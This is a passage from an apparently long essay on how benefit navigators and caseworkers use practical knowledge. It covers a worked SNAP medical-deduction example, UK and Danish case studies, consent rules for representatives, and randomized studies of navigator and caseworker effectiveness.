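The medical deduction is $200 because the first $35 doesn't count. It also increases her shelter deduction. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a household can deduct shelter costs that exceed half of its income after the other deductions. The $200 deduction lowers that threshold by $100, so another $100 of her rent and utilities becomes deductible, and her net income falls by $300 in all.

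A household's monthly SNAP benefit is the maximum for its size, $306 for one person, minus 30 percent of its net income. The $300 fall in net income therefore raises her benefit by $90 a month. If she went without that increase for 24 months, the longest ordinary certification period for an older person in USDA's *State Options Report*, she would lose $2,160 at current rates.

The gain would be different if some of the facts changed:

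- If her shelter costs were only $400, they wouldn't exceed half of her adjusted income before or after the medical deduction. She would gain $60, because only the $200 medical deduction would count.
- If they were $450, they would pass the threshold only after the medical deduction. Her net income would fall by $250, and she would gain $75.
- If the formula gave her less than $25 before she reported the costs, she would already be getting the $25 minimum for a household of one or two. Part of the $90 would only bring the formula up to that level.
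- If her benefit were already within $90 of the maximum, she would gain only the difference.

In these states, the $769 cap on the shelter deduction applies only to households without an elderly or disabled member, so it doesn't apply to her. The agency also wouldn't necessarily use her actual utility bills. According to USDA, 49 of the 53 state and territorial agencies in October 2024 required households that qualified for a standard utility allowance to use it.

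### Which medical costs count?

The Code of Federal Regulations allows deductions for prescriptions, over-the-counter medicines that a health professional has approved, dental care, dentures, hearing aids, glasses, health insurance premiums and reasonable travel costs for treatment. It excludes special diets. The client must be responsible for the costs herself, so she can't deduct a bill that insurance reimburses.

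The rules cover some costs that would be hard to guess from the phrase "medical expenses", such as a guide dog's food and vet bills. Louisiana's *SNAP Deductions* (2026) allows a household to claim a deceased member's medical costs if the remaining members are legally responsible for the debt. A recently widowed client might not realise that her husband's hospital bill could affect her own food benefits.

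States can also seek federal permission to use a standard medical deduction instead of calculating actual costs, as the Food Research & Action Center's *Best Practice for Creating a Standard Medical Deduction for SNAP* explains. In New Hampshire DHHS's *Medical Deduction* (2003), households that proved they spent more than $35 a month received a standard deduction of $83, or more if their verified costs exceeded that amount. The figures are old, but they show why a navigator has to know the state's method before promising this client exactly $90.

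Many eligible people probably miss the deduction. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2014) reported that only about 12 percent of households with elderly or disabled members claimed it. That figure is more than a decade old, and some of the other households would have had no qualifying costs. Still, the Center considered the deduction underused, and the Food Research & Action Center's *U.S. Hunger Solutions* reached the same conclusion.

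### Should she appeal or report the costs?

Before steering the client away from an appeal, the navigator has to ask whether the client has already told the agency about the costs. If she mentioned them at her interview and the eligibility worker left them out, the agency may have made a mistake, and an appeal could be the right response. If she never mentioned them, the award was probably correct given the information the agency had, and reporting the costs is likely to help her sooner than an appeal would.

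States may postpone changes to a deduction a household already has, but the Code of Federal Regulations requires them to act on a new one. The increase must start no later than the first monthly benefit issued at least ten days after the report. If her benefits arrive on the first of the month, reporting the costs on May 15 would increase her June payment, while reporting them on May 28 could delay the increase until July. A state-level appeal, by contrast, can take up to 60 days. The increase doesn't normally cover the months before she reported the costs, so the navigator should help her report them that day.

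The state may require proof before it pays the higher amount, but must give her ten days to provide it. The timetable still runs from the day she reported the costs if she meets that deadline, but from the day she sends the proof if she misses it.

A client usually has no duty to report higher medical costs between scheduled reviews, so a worker who asks only whether the client has met her reporting duties will miss a chance to increase her benefits. In Massachusetts, clients can choose to report these costs, and the agency must increase their benefits if they qualify for more, according to MassLegalServices' *What is Simplified Reporting and when must I report changes to DTA?*.

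Contacting the agency can also reduce a client's benefits, because some states act on every reported change. If her pension has risen too, the navigator should work out the combined effect before the client calls, and tell her which changes she must report. She still has to report those changes, but she should know what to expect.

### Changing the question without taking over

The navigator could begin by saying, "You can appeal, and I'll help you if you want to. First, can I ask what you spend on your health each month?" This answers the client's question and gives her a reason to answer the navigator's. If she has unreported costs, the navigator can explain that reporting them might get her about $90 a month and that she can still appeal.

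The Code of Federal Regulations lets a household dispute its current benefit at any time during the certification period, and forbids anyone to interfere with its freedom to request a hearing. If the household has already appealed, agency staff may discuss withdrawing the appeal once the problem seems resolved, but they can't pressure the household to do so. A state that accepts a spoken withdrawal must confirm it in writing and give the household ten days to change its mind.

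She might still want a hearing because she thinks the agency counted her income wrongly. She might also prefer not to show her prescriptions to an eligibility worker, even for $90 a month. The navigator should make sure she understands what she would be giving up, then help with the option she chooses.

Workers can misframe problems too. One librarian told Taylor that staff redefined the user's problem to match their search strategy. Taylor thought this could have large implications if taken at face value, because librarians know the rules of the system and their users generally don't. Benefits workers have the same advantage over their clients. A navigator who enrols people in SNAP may be too quick to treat every shortage of money as a SNAP problem.

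Even the medical deduction may not be the best answer here. It returns at most 45 cents for each dollar of medical costs above $35, so the client would still pay most of the $235 herself. If Medicaid or another program paid the whole amount, she would lose the $90 from the deduction but still be $145 a month better off than with it. The navigator should therefore also ask whether she needs to pay these bills at all.

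## What do they know about how the system works in practice?

Federal rules govern what the agency must do when the 67-year-old reports her medical costs. To get the agency to act, she also needs to know which phone number someone will answer and whether that worker will accept a pharmacy printout as proof. Navigators and caseworkers learn this by dealing with the same offices week after week.

### Proof, telephone numbers and timing

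Clients often can't tell what an office wants until it asks them. Coffey, Sonoda and Wagner (2024), in *Accessing Public Benefits in Philadelphia*, spoke to 26 people who had tried to claim benefits there. One said the state's website asked for documents without specifying which, so applicants found out only when the office called or emailed. The agency rejected another applicant's claim but approved it after a caseworker helped with the proper documents. Workers can also give bad advice. An independent contractor found no suitable box on the forms and said case managers often recommended ticking an incorrect one.

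In California, where SNAP is called CalFresh, self-employed people can deduct 40 percent of their income automatically, so the county counts only $600 of a driver's $1,000 a month. A caseworker told Code for America, a nonprofit that runs an online CalFresh application service, that clients can prove this income by writing down their name, hours and monthly earnings (*Overcoming Barriers*, 2019). Applicants typically didn't learn this until their interview. The nonprofit also found that many people with casual work didn't think of themselves as self-employed, so they would have had no reason to look up the rule.

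California's 58 counties run the program separately. When Anderson (2024) began comparing their phone systems for *County Public Benefits Phone Systems in California*, there was no public record of which system each county used. One client in Alameda County had an assigned caseworker who sometimes didn't answer voicemails, and the county replaced that caseworker without notice. In San Diego County, clients speak to whoever is handling that stage of the case. One client there wanted old notices added to an online account and kept calling until someone knew how to do it. Most clients can't tell whether a worker who refuses a request just doesn't know how to do it, but a navigator who knows the task is possible will try again. Anderson interviewed only a small, hand-picked group, so these cases don't show how common the problem is.

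Timing matters as well. Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller (2021), in *Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making*, studied caseworkers in Danish job centres, who help unemployed people find work and enforce the conditions attached to their benefits. At a 2019 workshop, they described a fictional client with arthritis and early signs of depression to 35 to 40 caseworkers, and asked which decisions an algorithm could make or advise on. Requesting medical records seemed the simplest decision. Of the 23 caseworkers who voted on it, nine would have let the algorithm decide and 14 would have taken its advice.

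The decision sounded harder when caseworkers talked about real clients in later interviews. Doctors may still be working out a diagnosis, in which case the record won't help much. Someone who lost a job after quarrelling with the boss may not need a medical record at all. Some clients also take a request for one as a sign of distrust, which can damage a relationship that the caseworker needs. Flügge and colleagues concluded that caseworkers oversimplify their decisions when discussing them in the abstract. That is plausible, but only nine or ten people at the workshop had worked in job centres, so the interviewees may have known more about the job than the workshop participants did.

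One interviewee, a caseworker, had a client who had abused cannabis for years. Neither the drug use nor treatment for it excused her from requirements such as applying for two jobs a week. The caseworker registered her as on sick leave until their next meeting so that she could start treatment, and suggested that they meet her rehabilitation counsellor together. The caseworker expected that the woman would otherwise miss either her treatment or her job centre appointments, and missed appointments would lead to a financial penalty. Flügge and colleagues describe such decisions as bending the rules within the flexibility of the law. A stricter colleague might have called the sick leave a false entry, and whether an AI assistant should ever suggest it is a separate question.

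### Marianne's case

*A Case Study of Casework Tinkering* (Nygaard-Christensen, Bjerge and Oute, 2018) uses "tinkering" for the way caseworkers piece together help, by trial and error, for people whose problems no standard service fits. Tinkering takes detailed knowledge of services, rules and exceptions, so the word doesn't imply careless work. The paper's example is a woman it calls Marianne, who lived at the Oasis, a temporary home in Denmark for people with both psychiatric and drug problems.

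Marianne was in her thirties and had a diagnosis of schizophrenia. She used several drugs, and her son was in foster care. She had recently begun to feel bugs crawling on her skin, and had hurt herself trying to remove them. She wanted to stop using drugs and be free of her anxiety, and hoped one day to have her own apartment and regain custody of her son. Her caseworkers wanted her to enter a psychiatric hospital first, but she refused.

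Six caseworkers from housing, drug treatment, psychiatry and employment services held a joint meeting about Marianne without inviting her. She had let the researchers observe her care and read her files but declined an interview, so what we know of her wishes comes from professionals. The researchers also interviewed caseworkers and spent time at the Oasis. They found that the staff kept returning to three questions: what services existed, how to adjust them, and whether they could describe Marianne in a way that fitted those services.

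Psychiatric care was the most obvious service for Marianne, but it had already failed. Staff had repeatedly contacted her doctor, and she had been admitted to the psychiatric ward, which released her the next day. Another referral would probably not have helped. To commit her against her will, staff would have had to show that she was a danger to herself or others, and her psychiatrist opposed it. Lise, a social worker from the employment department, could have offered more if Marianne had stopped using drugs. Lise admitted that even she sometimes had to ring reception to find out whom to call.

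They also considered changing the order of the steps. Lise said Marianne had explained her refusal by saying of the hospital, "there I just get a room. Here I have people." One caseworker wondered whether Marianne would respond better to an offer of outpatient drug treatment, since she wanted to get clean. The psychiatric nurse suggested presenting a hospital stay as the first stage of that plan.

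Meanwhile, the staff made exceptions for Marianne. The Oasis was meant for short stays, but nobody was trying to move her. Residents who smoked in their rooms faced a 24-hour suspension, but the director exempted Marianne after the penalty repeatedly failed to stop her. This was risky because she had also tried to set fire to the bugs. Staff let her sleep in the activity room, where she felt safer near them. Other residents complained of favouritism.

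The group also described Marianne so that she would fit a service, which was more troubling. The director said she was psychotic. Petra, a manager in drug treatment, thought the bugs might be a reaction to what Marianne was going through and would fade in a stable environment, but the others soon went back to discussing psychosis. The director also read out a 2011 test that put Marianne's IQ at 77, and the group treated her as cognitively impaired. The score could not justify compulsory treatment, but it supported their view that she didn't know what was best for her.

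Marianne's psychiatrist had rejected that test as invalid. Marianne had taken it years earlier, while using drugs, and hadn't cooperated. She had also finished basic schooling with average results. All this was in her psychiatric file, but nobody mentioned it. Lise told the researchers afterwards that the low score didn't match her own experience of Marianne. The psychiatric nurse said she didn't question whether Marianne was psychotic, because the staff at the Oasis knew Marianne better.

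The meeting produced no clear plan. Marianne was not committed to hospital, but her medication was changed, and at a later meeting one of her caseworkers reported that she seemed somewhat more stable. Nygaard-Christensen and colleagues suggest that the joint discussion helped. It may have, but the evidence is one caseworker's impression, and the new medication could have worked just as well without the discussion.

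The smoking exemption and the IQ score show why it matters what caseworkers adjust. Staff could see whether the exemption was working and withdraw it if it wasn't. But a wrong description of Marianne could affect every later decision about her, and she wasn't in the room to dispute it.

### "Ethical fixes" in Portsmouth

Advisers outside the deciding agency usually can't grant exemptions, so they try to strengthen the evidence and influence the officials who assess it. Forbess (2020), in *Redistribution Dilemmas and Ethical Commitments*, calls their improvised solutions "ethical fixes" because advisers use them to make the system work more fairly. Forbess documented about 200 meetings between advisers and clients in London and Portsmouth after the 2013 legal aid cuts.

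One adviser, Moira, spent two days a week helping patients in a psychiatric hospital in Portsmouth. She had worked for ten years at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), the main British benefits agency, in jobs ranging from assessing claims to investigating fraud. The hospital was short of beds and often discharged patients with less than a day's notice, even if they were homeless. The council had a legal duty to house some vulnerable people, including psychiatric patients, but wanted strong medical evidence first.

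Few patients or nurses knew what that evidence had to contain. The council required a risk assessment for everyone it housed, but some nurses thought only patients with risky behaviour needed one. In Moira's first week, the hospital discharged a suicidal young woman and sent her to a housing interview without an assessment. Although she had gone to the right office, the council official sent her back because she had no assessment, and the hospital readmitted her.

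Moira knew that a single letter could cover the diagnosis, care plan, medication and a short risk assessment. When a colleague worried that a doctor had to sign it, she told him a letter with the National Health Service logo would do. She was on first-name terms with many of the council's case managers and phoned them to explain what a diagnosis meant, what housing might suit the patient and when the evidence would arrive. She also knew that officials discouraged some applicants, but tended to accept the application and provide temporary housing if the person returned with an adviser who might seek a legal review.

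Getting the hospital to adopt Moira's methods was harder. She and a colleague wrote a form letter containing everything the council needed, and the matron approved it, but the nurses seemed reluctant to use it. They were already overloaded with paperwork and saw housing as outside their job. At Moira's insistence, the hospital named a discharge coordinator, but months later she still wasn't sure how official the role was.

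Portsmouth's housing office, the landlord of about 15,000 council properties, used similar knowledge for a different reason. It had retrained the officers who chased tenants for rent as benefits advisers. They knew that missing a job interview could stop a tenant's unemployment benefit, which also stopped the rent subsidy, and that the tenant then had to deal with two separate offices to restore them. One officer, Sian, visited a severely disabled man who didn't know that a mistake at the job centre had put him in arrears. She followed up the mistake and helped him apply for another benefit. He had enough savings to clear the debt, but she told him it would be unfair for him to pay it.

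The council also gained when its tenants received more money, and it moved faster to evict those who didn't cooperate, so tenants might reasonably have hesitated to tell these advisers everything. But Forbess doesn't dismiss the officers' help as a cover for debt collection, and Sian's refusal to take the man's savings supports that view.

### Who may speak for the client?

Knowing whom to call helps only if that person will talk to you. SNAP clients can name an authorized representative. Britain is more complicated because the rules on consent vary from benefit to benefit, as the Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), a charity that publishes guides for advisers, points out.

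Under DWP's *Working with representatives*, which covers benefits other than Universal Credit, staff first check that callers are who they claim to be by calling back on a known number, asking the client, or knowing the caller. They must then establish that the client has agreed. Written authority covers only one piece of business, and an appeal usually needs a new authority. If there is no written authority and the client isn't there, staff may infer consent from what the caller knows, such as the contents of a recent letter, and from whether the caller asks questions the client would ask. An adviser who understands benefits is therefore more likely to sound like a genuine representative.

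The inference allows staff to give out information, but not to accept a change of circumstances from the representative unless the client is on the line. CPAG's *Other DWP benefits* advises callers to have details such as the date of the last payment ready, and to add the client to the call if the worker still refuses. People with formal legal power to act, such as attorneys and appointees, avoid these checks because DWP treats them as if they were the client.

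Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes, has stricter rules. DWP's *Consent and disclosure* requires the client's explicit consent before staff can disclose information to a representative. Organisations complained that this wasn't working well for them or their clients, according to the Social Security Advisory Committee's *Consent in Universal Credit* (2019). The committee, which advises the government, recommended allowing implied consent with safeguards, but DWP agreed only to look for ways to improve explicit consent. Members of Parliament can get answers about a constituent without explicit consent, according to DWP's *Get help with your Universal Credit claim*, so an adviser who gets nowhere might ask the client's MP to enquire. Scotland's own benefits agency, Social Security Scotland, makes some allowance for emergencies. Its *Client Representative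 Guidelines* gives the example of a client who suddenly falls ill and can't speak on the telephone.

Even when an adviser follows the consent rules, helpline staff may not accept the client's consent. *UC working with representatives guidelines not followed on the phone line* (JAS1, 2020), a thread on the advisers' forum Rightsnet, describes a client who couldn't use the telephone because of her mental health. She gave consent in her online Universal Credit account, as the published guidance allowed. Helpline staff refused to accept it, said someone would have to telephone her, and dismissed the guidance as merely "public". Another adviser then posted what appeared to be the internal guidance, which also allowed consent through the account.

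The replies described ways to get past the helpline. One adviser recommended taking the agent's name and asking for a supervisor, which JAS1 said usually worked in the end. That adviser preferred to get the client's permission to use the online account and post the question there as if from the client. This may be quicker, but it hides from DWP who is asking. Several people recommended escalating locally, including to the partnership manager, a DWP official who deals with outside organisations. JAS1 contacted hers "sparingly" because the manager was so helpful.

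Standing also affects referrals. In a warm handover, the worker contacts the next service and introduces the client's case, instead of just giving the client a number. Moira's calls to the council did this, as would the joint meeting the Danish caseworker proposed with the rehabilitation counsellor. The client doesn't have to tell the whole story again, and the worker finds out immediately if the service won't help. But the worker needs the client's permission to share the story and someone at the other end who will take the call.

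### What could a shared database hold?

People can write much of this knowledge down. Code for America turned what caseworkers knew about proof of self-employment into an online template. Of 2,002 self-employed applicants, 22 percent used it to submit a statement of their income. About 33 percent of applicants who saw the template sent some proof of their work, compared with 29 percent of those who didn't see it. Counties therefore received more proof before the interview, but approval rates in early results were almost the same, so it's not clear that the template helped more people get benefits. Some caseworkers still seemed to want the information on a county form, and a database could record that too.

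Other advantages depend on permission or on a relationship. San Diego County gives community organisations a PIN for a priority telephone line, where they usually wait 5 to 10 minutes, while callers to the public line often wait 30 to 40. San Francisco lets staff at one food bank view their clients' case records, so they can answer many questions without calling the county. In a county that Anderson doesn't name, a navigator kept reaching the same county worker by telephone, and they worked so well together that the worker now calls the navigator every morning to go over the previous day's cases.

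| What the helper relies on | What others could look up | What they would still need |
|---|---|---|
| A self-written statement of income | The template and the county's preferred form | A worker who accepts it |
| San Diego's priority line | How an organisation can request a PIN | The PIN |
| San Francisco's case records | How to read them | Permission from the county |
| A DWP partnership manager | Her email address | Her time and goodwill |
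| The daily call from a county worker | The fact that such calls can work | That worker's trust |

A PIN works for anyone in the organisation, even on their first day. Agencies can therefore formalise some of the access that navigators otherwise get through personal contacts. They could in principle give an AI assistant such access too, but adding the telephone number to its database wouldn't be enough. The morning call is harder to transfer, because it depends on the county worker having learned from experience that this navigator's cases are worth the time. If the navigator leaves, a successor may have to earn that trust again.

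Even knowledge that can be written down goes out of date. One Rightsnet adviser listed the details needed to get through to a client's Universal Credit team, but warned that the list might be old because the adviser rarely called the helpline. Workers in the same office can also differ. Another adviser recalled that among any five team leaders at the Pension Service, one would defy the guidance and one wouldn't know it existed. A database entry should therefore include its date and source, and be read as a description of what usually happens. An entry also helps only if someone uses it. Six professionals discussed Marianne without mentioning the psychiatrist's objections to her IQ test, which were already on file.

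### Are workarounds fair?

Workarounds help people who find a skilled helper but may leave everyone else no better off. Forbess concludes that because good advisers are scarce, their workarounds create a new inequality between people who get advice and people who don't. Moira was at the hospital only two days a week, so patients discharged on other days could miss out on housing.

The objection is strongest when clients compete for something scarce. If Moira gets a patient into one of the council's few homes, someone else may wait longer. In SNAP, a household that claims its full medical deduction doesn't reduce anyone else's benefit, but clients still compete for workers' time. If San Diego's priority line draws staff from the public line, ordinary callers may wait longer, although navigators may make up for this by asking precise questions and answering simple ones themselves. San Francisco's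 arrangement avoids the problem, since a navigator who can look up the answer doesn't join the queue.

Defenders of workarounds can reply that the ordinary process isn't neutral either. Many of Moira's clients were too ill to cope with the forms, deadlines and telephone menus, so treating everyone alike favoured people who were well. This is a good argument for helping clients get what the law already promises them, but a less convincing one for Marianne's smoking exemption. The other residents still had to obey the rule, so staff would need to explain why her circumstances justified the difference.

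Helpers can also use what they learn from one case to change the process for everyone. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities calls this administrative advocacy. Its *Using Administrative Advocacy to Improve Access to Medicaid, SNAP, TANF, and WIC* advises advocates to build relationships with agency staff and use those relationships to remove barriers. Its *Using Administrative Advocacy to Improve Access to Public Benefits* lists aims such as ending requests for proof that agencies no longer need and letting clients collect benefit cards at the counter. Either change would help even clients who have never met a navigator. But a workaround can take away the pressure for reform. When a supervisor quietly overrules the helpline for JAS1, the client gets help, but the next adviser has the same argument unless someone reports the pattern. Another forum member offered to raise the problem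 with DWP.

Helpers still have to decide whom to help. Dan, the hospital's discharge coordinator, tended to play down the needs of patients with a history of violence or prison. Moira tried to help anyone who asked, including a woman who wanted council housing because she believed the home she owned was haunted. Moira's approach avoids judging who deserves help, but it can miss people who never ask. One severely depressed patient had been on the ward for a long time and wouldn't speak to anyone. The matron, whom Moira's work had helped persuade, decided to look into the patient's background. Nurses visited her home and found that she had apparently lived without income for more than ten years.

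## Does their skill improve what happens to clients?

Some of Moira's patients might have found housing without her. Researchers can estimate how much difference help makes by offering it to some people at random and comparing them with the rest. They have done this in Pennsylvania and Seattle, in trials that also tested how much people benefit from information alone, without a helper.

### SNAP letters in Pennsylvania

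Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019), in *Take-Up and Targeting*, studied 31,888 Pennsylvanians aged 60 and over who weren't enrolled in SNAP, the food benefits program, but probably qualified because they had Medicaid. In 2016, they randomly split these people into three equal groups. The first group received nothing. The second received a letter from the head of the state's human services department, saying they might qualify and giving the department's phone number. Most of those who didn't call got a reminder postcard eight weeks later. The third group received almost the same letter and postcard, but with the phone number of Benefits Data Trust, a nonprofit whose staff helped callers apply.

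The staff asked questions, filled in the application and submitted it. They told callers which documents to send, offered to check them, and dealt with the agency's queries afterwards. They also asked about income and expenses in detail to find deductions that would increase the benefit. Callers who applied spent an average of 47 minutes on the phone with them.

| Result after nine months | No letter | Letter only | Letter and help |
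|---|---:|---:|---:|
| People compared | 10,630 | 5,314 | 10,629 |
| Called the number | – | 29% | 30% |
| Applied for SNAP | 8% | 15% | 24% |
| Enrolled in SNAP | 6% | 11% | 18% |
| Applicants rejected | 23% | 27% | 26% |

The letter-only figures leave out people who received two variants of the mailing, one of which had no postcard.

The letter raised enrolment by about five percentage points, and the offer of help added another seven. About the same share of people called in both groups, so the offer of help doesn't seem to have attracted more callers. The difference arose after they called. Of those who reached Benefits Data Trust, 45 percent enrolled, compared with 23 percent of those who called the department. About 90 percent of the effect remained after 23 months, so most of these people would not have enrolled on their own a little later.

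Finkelstein and Notowidigdo put the cost of each additional enrollee at about $20 with the letter alone and $60 with the letter and help. On those rough figures, each person who enrolled with help but wouldn't have with the letter alone cost about $85. That is cheap compared with the average SNAP benefit for older people, about $1,500 a year.

But neither approach was good at reaching the people who needed SNAP most. People who enrolled because of the letter or the help qualified for smaller benefits and had fewer hospital visits and chronic illnesses than people who enrolled without either. The 70 percent who never called looked needier than those who did. A helper who waits for calls will miss people like the silent patient in Portsmouth.

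### Housing navigators in Seattle

In *Creating Moves to Opportunity*, Bergman, Chetty and colleagues (2024) tested a more intensive kind of help. They studied families in and around Seattle who had a child under 15 and had just received a housing voucher, which pays part of the rent. Families could use the voucher anywhere in the area, but few moved to "high-opportunity" neighbourhoods, where children from poor families had gone on to earn more as adults. The researchers wanted to know whether families preferred to live elsewhere or had trouble getting into these neighbourhoods.

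In the first trial, half the families were offered a navigator from a nonprofit. The navigators spent about six hours on each family. They explained where the high-opportunity areas were, helped with rental documents and credit history problems, looked for homes and approached landlords. They could also pay deposits and application fees, which averaged $1,060 per family. Of the families offered this service, 53 percent moved to a high-opportunity area, compared with 15 percent of the others.

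The service cost $2,670 per family, not counting the larger rent subsidies that families needed in more expensive areas. Three years later, 59 percent of the families offered a navigator lived in high-opportunity areas, compared with 22 percent of the rest. They were also more likely to be very satisfied with their new neighbourhood (64 percent against 46 percent), so navigators don't seem to have talked them into moves they regretted. The trial is good evidence that navigators can make one option much easier to take. However, they helped only with moves to high-opportunity areas, so it isn't good evidence that they can work out which option suits each family.

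The second trial tested partial versions of the service alongside the full one. Some families got information and money for a move, but no help with searching. This increased moves to high-opportunity areas by nine percentage points, which could have been due to chance. The increase was 14 points for families who also got limited help from navigators, and 41 points for those who got the full service. Across both trials, which included 712 families, most of the effect therefore came from what navigators did during the search.

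To find out what that was, the researchers held 251 interviews with families, averaging two hours each. From the first 161, they identified five kinds of help:

- Navigators gave emotional support and kept in touch.
- They made a move seem possible to families whose earlier searches had failed.
- They helped prepare applications and "rental résumés".
- They introduced families to landlords and spoke on their behalf.
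- They paid fees and deposits at moments when a lease might otherwise have fallen through.

The researchers reported this list of five kinds of help before they collected data from the second trial. Separate reviewers then coded 90 new interviews without knowing which service each family had been offered. Families with the full service mentioned the five kinds of help often, and the other families mentioned them much less. This is a stricter check than most researchers attempt in interview studies, but part of the difference was inevitable because families without a navigator had no navigator's help to describe.

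Some families relied on navigators to search for homes, while others needed help negotiating with a landlord. Of the families who moved to a high-opportunity area, 47 percent rented from a landlord the navigators had found.

### Unemployment claims in Maine

Before the pandemic, fewer than one in five eligible jobless workers in the United States received unemployment benefits. In 2022, Maine began paying community groups, including worker organisations, to provide navigators who help people claim benefits. Evermore, Hertel-Fernandez and Madland surveyed the navigators' clients and compared them with similar people in northeastern states who had recently been unemployed (*Can Community Navigators Increase Access to Unemployment Insurance?*).

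The clients were more likely to apply, to receive benefits and to receive them within three weeks. They also reported less stress and difficulty in applying. The researchers report the direction of these differences but not their size, and navigators were not assigned at random. People who seek out a navigator may already be more determined to claim, which would make the program look more effective than it was. But many clients had disabilities or limited English, which would have the opposite effect.

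But the clients were more likely than other workers to suffer hardship while waiting for their money, even though it came sooner, and less likely to feel respected during the application. Evermore and colleagues think the second result may reflect the whole claims process rather than the navigators. That seems fair, since a navigator who translates a form can't change how the agency treats the applicant.

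### Was it skill or an extra pair of hands?

These studies compare people who were offered help with people who weren't, so they don't show whether a skilled helper gets better results than an unskilled one. A helper with no special insight could still have filled in forms, encouraged people to keep going and reminded them about deadlines.

In Pennsylvania, much of the benefit seems to have come from this sort of help. The agency rejected about the same proportion of applicants in all three groups, so the helpers seem to have made a difference mainly by getting more people to apply. The effect of the letter was also about 20 percent smaller without the reminder postcard.

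Benefits Data Trust also assigned callers to staff in rotation, so Finkelstein and Notowidigdo could compare staff members fairly. They found no statistically significant differences in how many people each got to apply or enrol. If individual talent had mattered a lot for these outcomes, some staff should have stood out.

Some evidence suggests that the helpers also improved the applications. Fewer of the rejections in the helped group were for apparent ineligibility, and more were because the applicant had withdrawn or missed an appointment. The help may have prevented errors while also drawing in people who weren't very committed to applying. These effects would offset each other in the overall rejection rate.

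Enrolment is also a crude measure of skill. The 67-year-old with unreported medical costs would count as one enrollee whether she received $66 a month or $156, so a helper's skill at finding deductions would not affect the enrolment figures. The staff might also have been similarly skilled if the organisation had already built good questions into its standard procedure.

The Seattle results are also hard to interpret. The full service cost about three times as much as the reduced one and had about three times the effect, which is what we would expect if hours mattered most. But someone had to decide how to use those hours, because one family needed a landlord's phone number and another needed help explaining an old debt. To measure the effect of that judgement alone, researchers would have to give experienced and inexperienced navigators the same time, money and contacts, and randomly assign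 families to them.

### Does it matter which caseworker a client gets?

Comparing caseworkers' results is usually misleading because caseworkers don't get the same clients. *What makes a good caseworker?* (Cederlöf, Söderström and Vikström, 2021) found that Swedish public employment offices tended to give job seekers with worse prospects to more experienced and better-educated caseworkers. But many offices assigned people by date of birth, so that one caseworker might take everyone born between the 1st and 5th of any month. These assignments were nearly random, so the researchers used them to compare caseworkers between 2003 and 2010.

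They found that caseworkers did differ. Compared with a job seeker who has an average caseworker, one whose caseworker is better than roughly five out of six colleagues would be three percentage points more likely to leave unemployment within 180 days, and would be unemployed for about 11 percent less time.

Most of the obvious qualifications did not predict which caseworkers would be good at the job. Education, having been unemployed themselves, and ability test scores (available only for men) made no clear difference. Clients of female caseworkers left unemployment about 3 percent sooner than clients of male caseworkers. Caseworkers with at least two years' experience did better than newer ones by a similar amount, but more years brought no further improvement.

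Caseworkers' actions mattered more. Those who met their clients more often than most of their colleagues shortened unemployment by 7.6 percent. Clients also left the unemployment register sooner when caseworkers made more use of work placements, which served partly to test whether people were ready to take a job, but not when they made more use of training and intensive job-search support. Some apparent skill may therefore be extra time or pressure. The agency's goal is a fast exit from unemployment, so a client who took a bad job to escape a placement would count as a success.

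*The Role of Caseworkers in Unemployment Insurance* (Schiprowski, 2020) used caseworkers' unexpected absences to study the effect of missed meetings among 379,358 Swiss job seekers and 2,250 caseworkers. Losing a meeting because the caseworker was absent lengthened unemployment by 12 days, or about 5 percent, even though colleagues took over around half of the missed meetings.

A lost meeting lengthened unemployment by 13 percent when the absent caseworker was in the more productive half of the office, but had no effect when the caseworker was in the less productive half. Clients of the less productive caseworkers also had fewer meetings, but a colleague who stepped in was likely to be better. These effects seem to have cancelled out, so the result doesn't mean that meetings with weaker caseworkers were useless.

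Schiprowski also found some evidence that people who met a productive caseworker were less likely to become unemployed again. That makes it less likely that these caseworkers succeeded just by pushing people into unsuitable jobs. They didn't assign people to noticeably more or fewer training and employment programs either. Schiprowski suggests they had personal qualities and ways of counselling that the records don't capture.

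This is some of the best evidence that individual skill matters, but it doesn't show which skills matter. The better caseworkers might have listened more carefully, known more employers or been firmer with people who had stopped looking for work. They also had a much less defined job than the Pennsylvania helpers, who guided callers through one application. Individual differences may matter more when a worker has months to advise someone and wide discretion over how to do it.

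### Choosing programs no better than chance

A caseworker who understands clients well should be able to choose the right service for each of them. *What is the value added by caseworkers?* (Lechner and Smith, 2007) tested this with records of unemployed people in Switzerland in 1998. It compared caseworkers' program choices with random assignment and with a statistical rule based on each person's recorded characteristics.

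The caseworkers' choices led to roughly the same employment rate as random assignment would have. The statistical rule did substantially better, even when the researchers limited the number of places on each program. These results seriously challenge the assumption that meeting a client gives a worker special insight into what will help.

These results call for caution, partly because the researchers had to estimate how people would have fared in programs they never entered. As Cederlöf and colleagues point out, studies of this kind generally assume that the records contain everything relevant to how offices assigned people. If a caseworker kept someone off a demanding course because of an unrecorded drinking problem, the estimates could make the caseworker's decision look worse than it was. Caseworkers may also have had aims other than employment, such as improving a client's confidence.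 These objections make it possible that the caseworkers chose well, but they aren't evidence that the caseworkers did.

Swiss officials later gave randomly chosen caseworkers statistical advice about which programs to use, in an experiment described in *Targeting Labour Market Programmes*. The caseworkers were free to ignore the advice, and most did, so the experiment couldn't establish whether following it would have helped more people find work.

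Lechner and Smith's result is compatible with Schiprowski's. A caseworker may be good at motivating someone to apply for jobs and still be bad at predicting whether a computer course will lead to one. Feedback may explain the difference. A navigator who sends the wrong document usually hears about it from the agency and can send a better one next time. A caseworker who puts someone on a course never finds out what would have happened on a different course, so even long experience may not correct a mistaken belief about who benefits.

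### Who gets the help?

Workers who can make exceptions can also make them unfairly, and the rough categories that Lipsky described can become stereotypes about who deserves help. *Implementing Equity and Equality at the Frontline*, a study of welfare-to-work offices in California, cites earlier research in which white clients received more services, such as childcare, while Black and Hispanic clients were more likely to have their benefits cut. It also cites a study of housing applications in which officials were 20 percentage points less likely to greet Hispanic applicants by name in emails than Black or white applicants.

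The California researchers compared two counties, which they called Bay and Central, and observed and interviewed 13 workers. Managers in Bay County emphasised treating everyone the same, regardless of race. Yet Hispanic clients were overrepresented among those whose benefits the county cut. White clients were overrepresented among those it excused from work requirements, while Black clients were underrepresented.

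Central County's managers put more emphasis on allowing for disadvantage. The researchers found no significant racial difference in exemptions there, and white clients were over-represented among people who lost benefits. We can't conclude that the managers' approach caused this, because one county was urban and the other rural and poorer. Racial differences in these outcomes don't prove prejudice either, since the groups may have differed in health, childcare or work. But a resourceful worker can help a client get an exemption, so an office should check who receives them.

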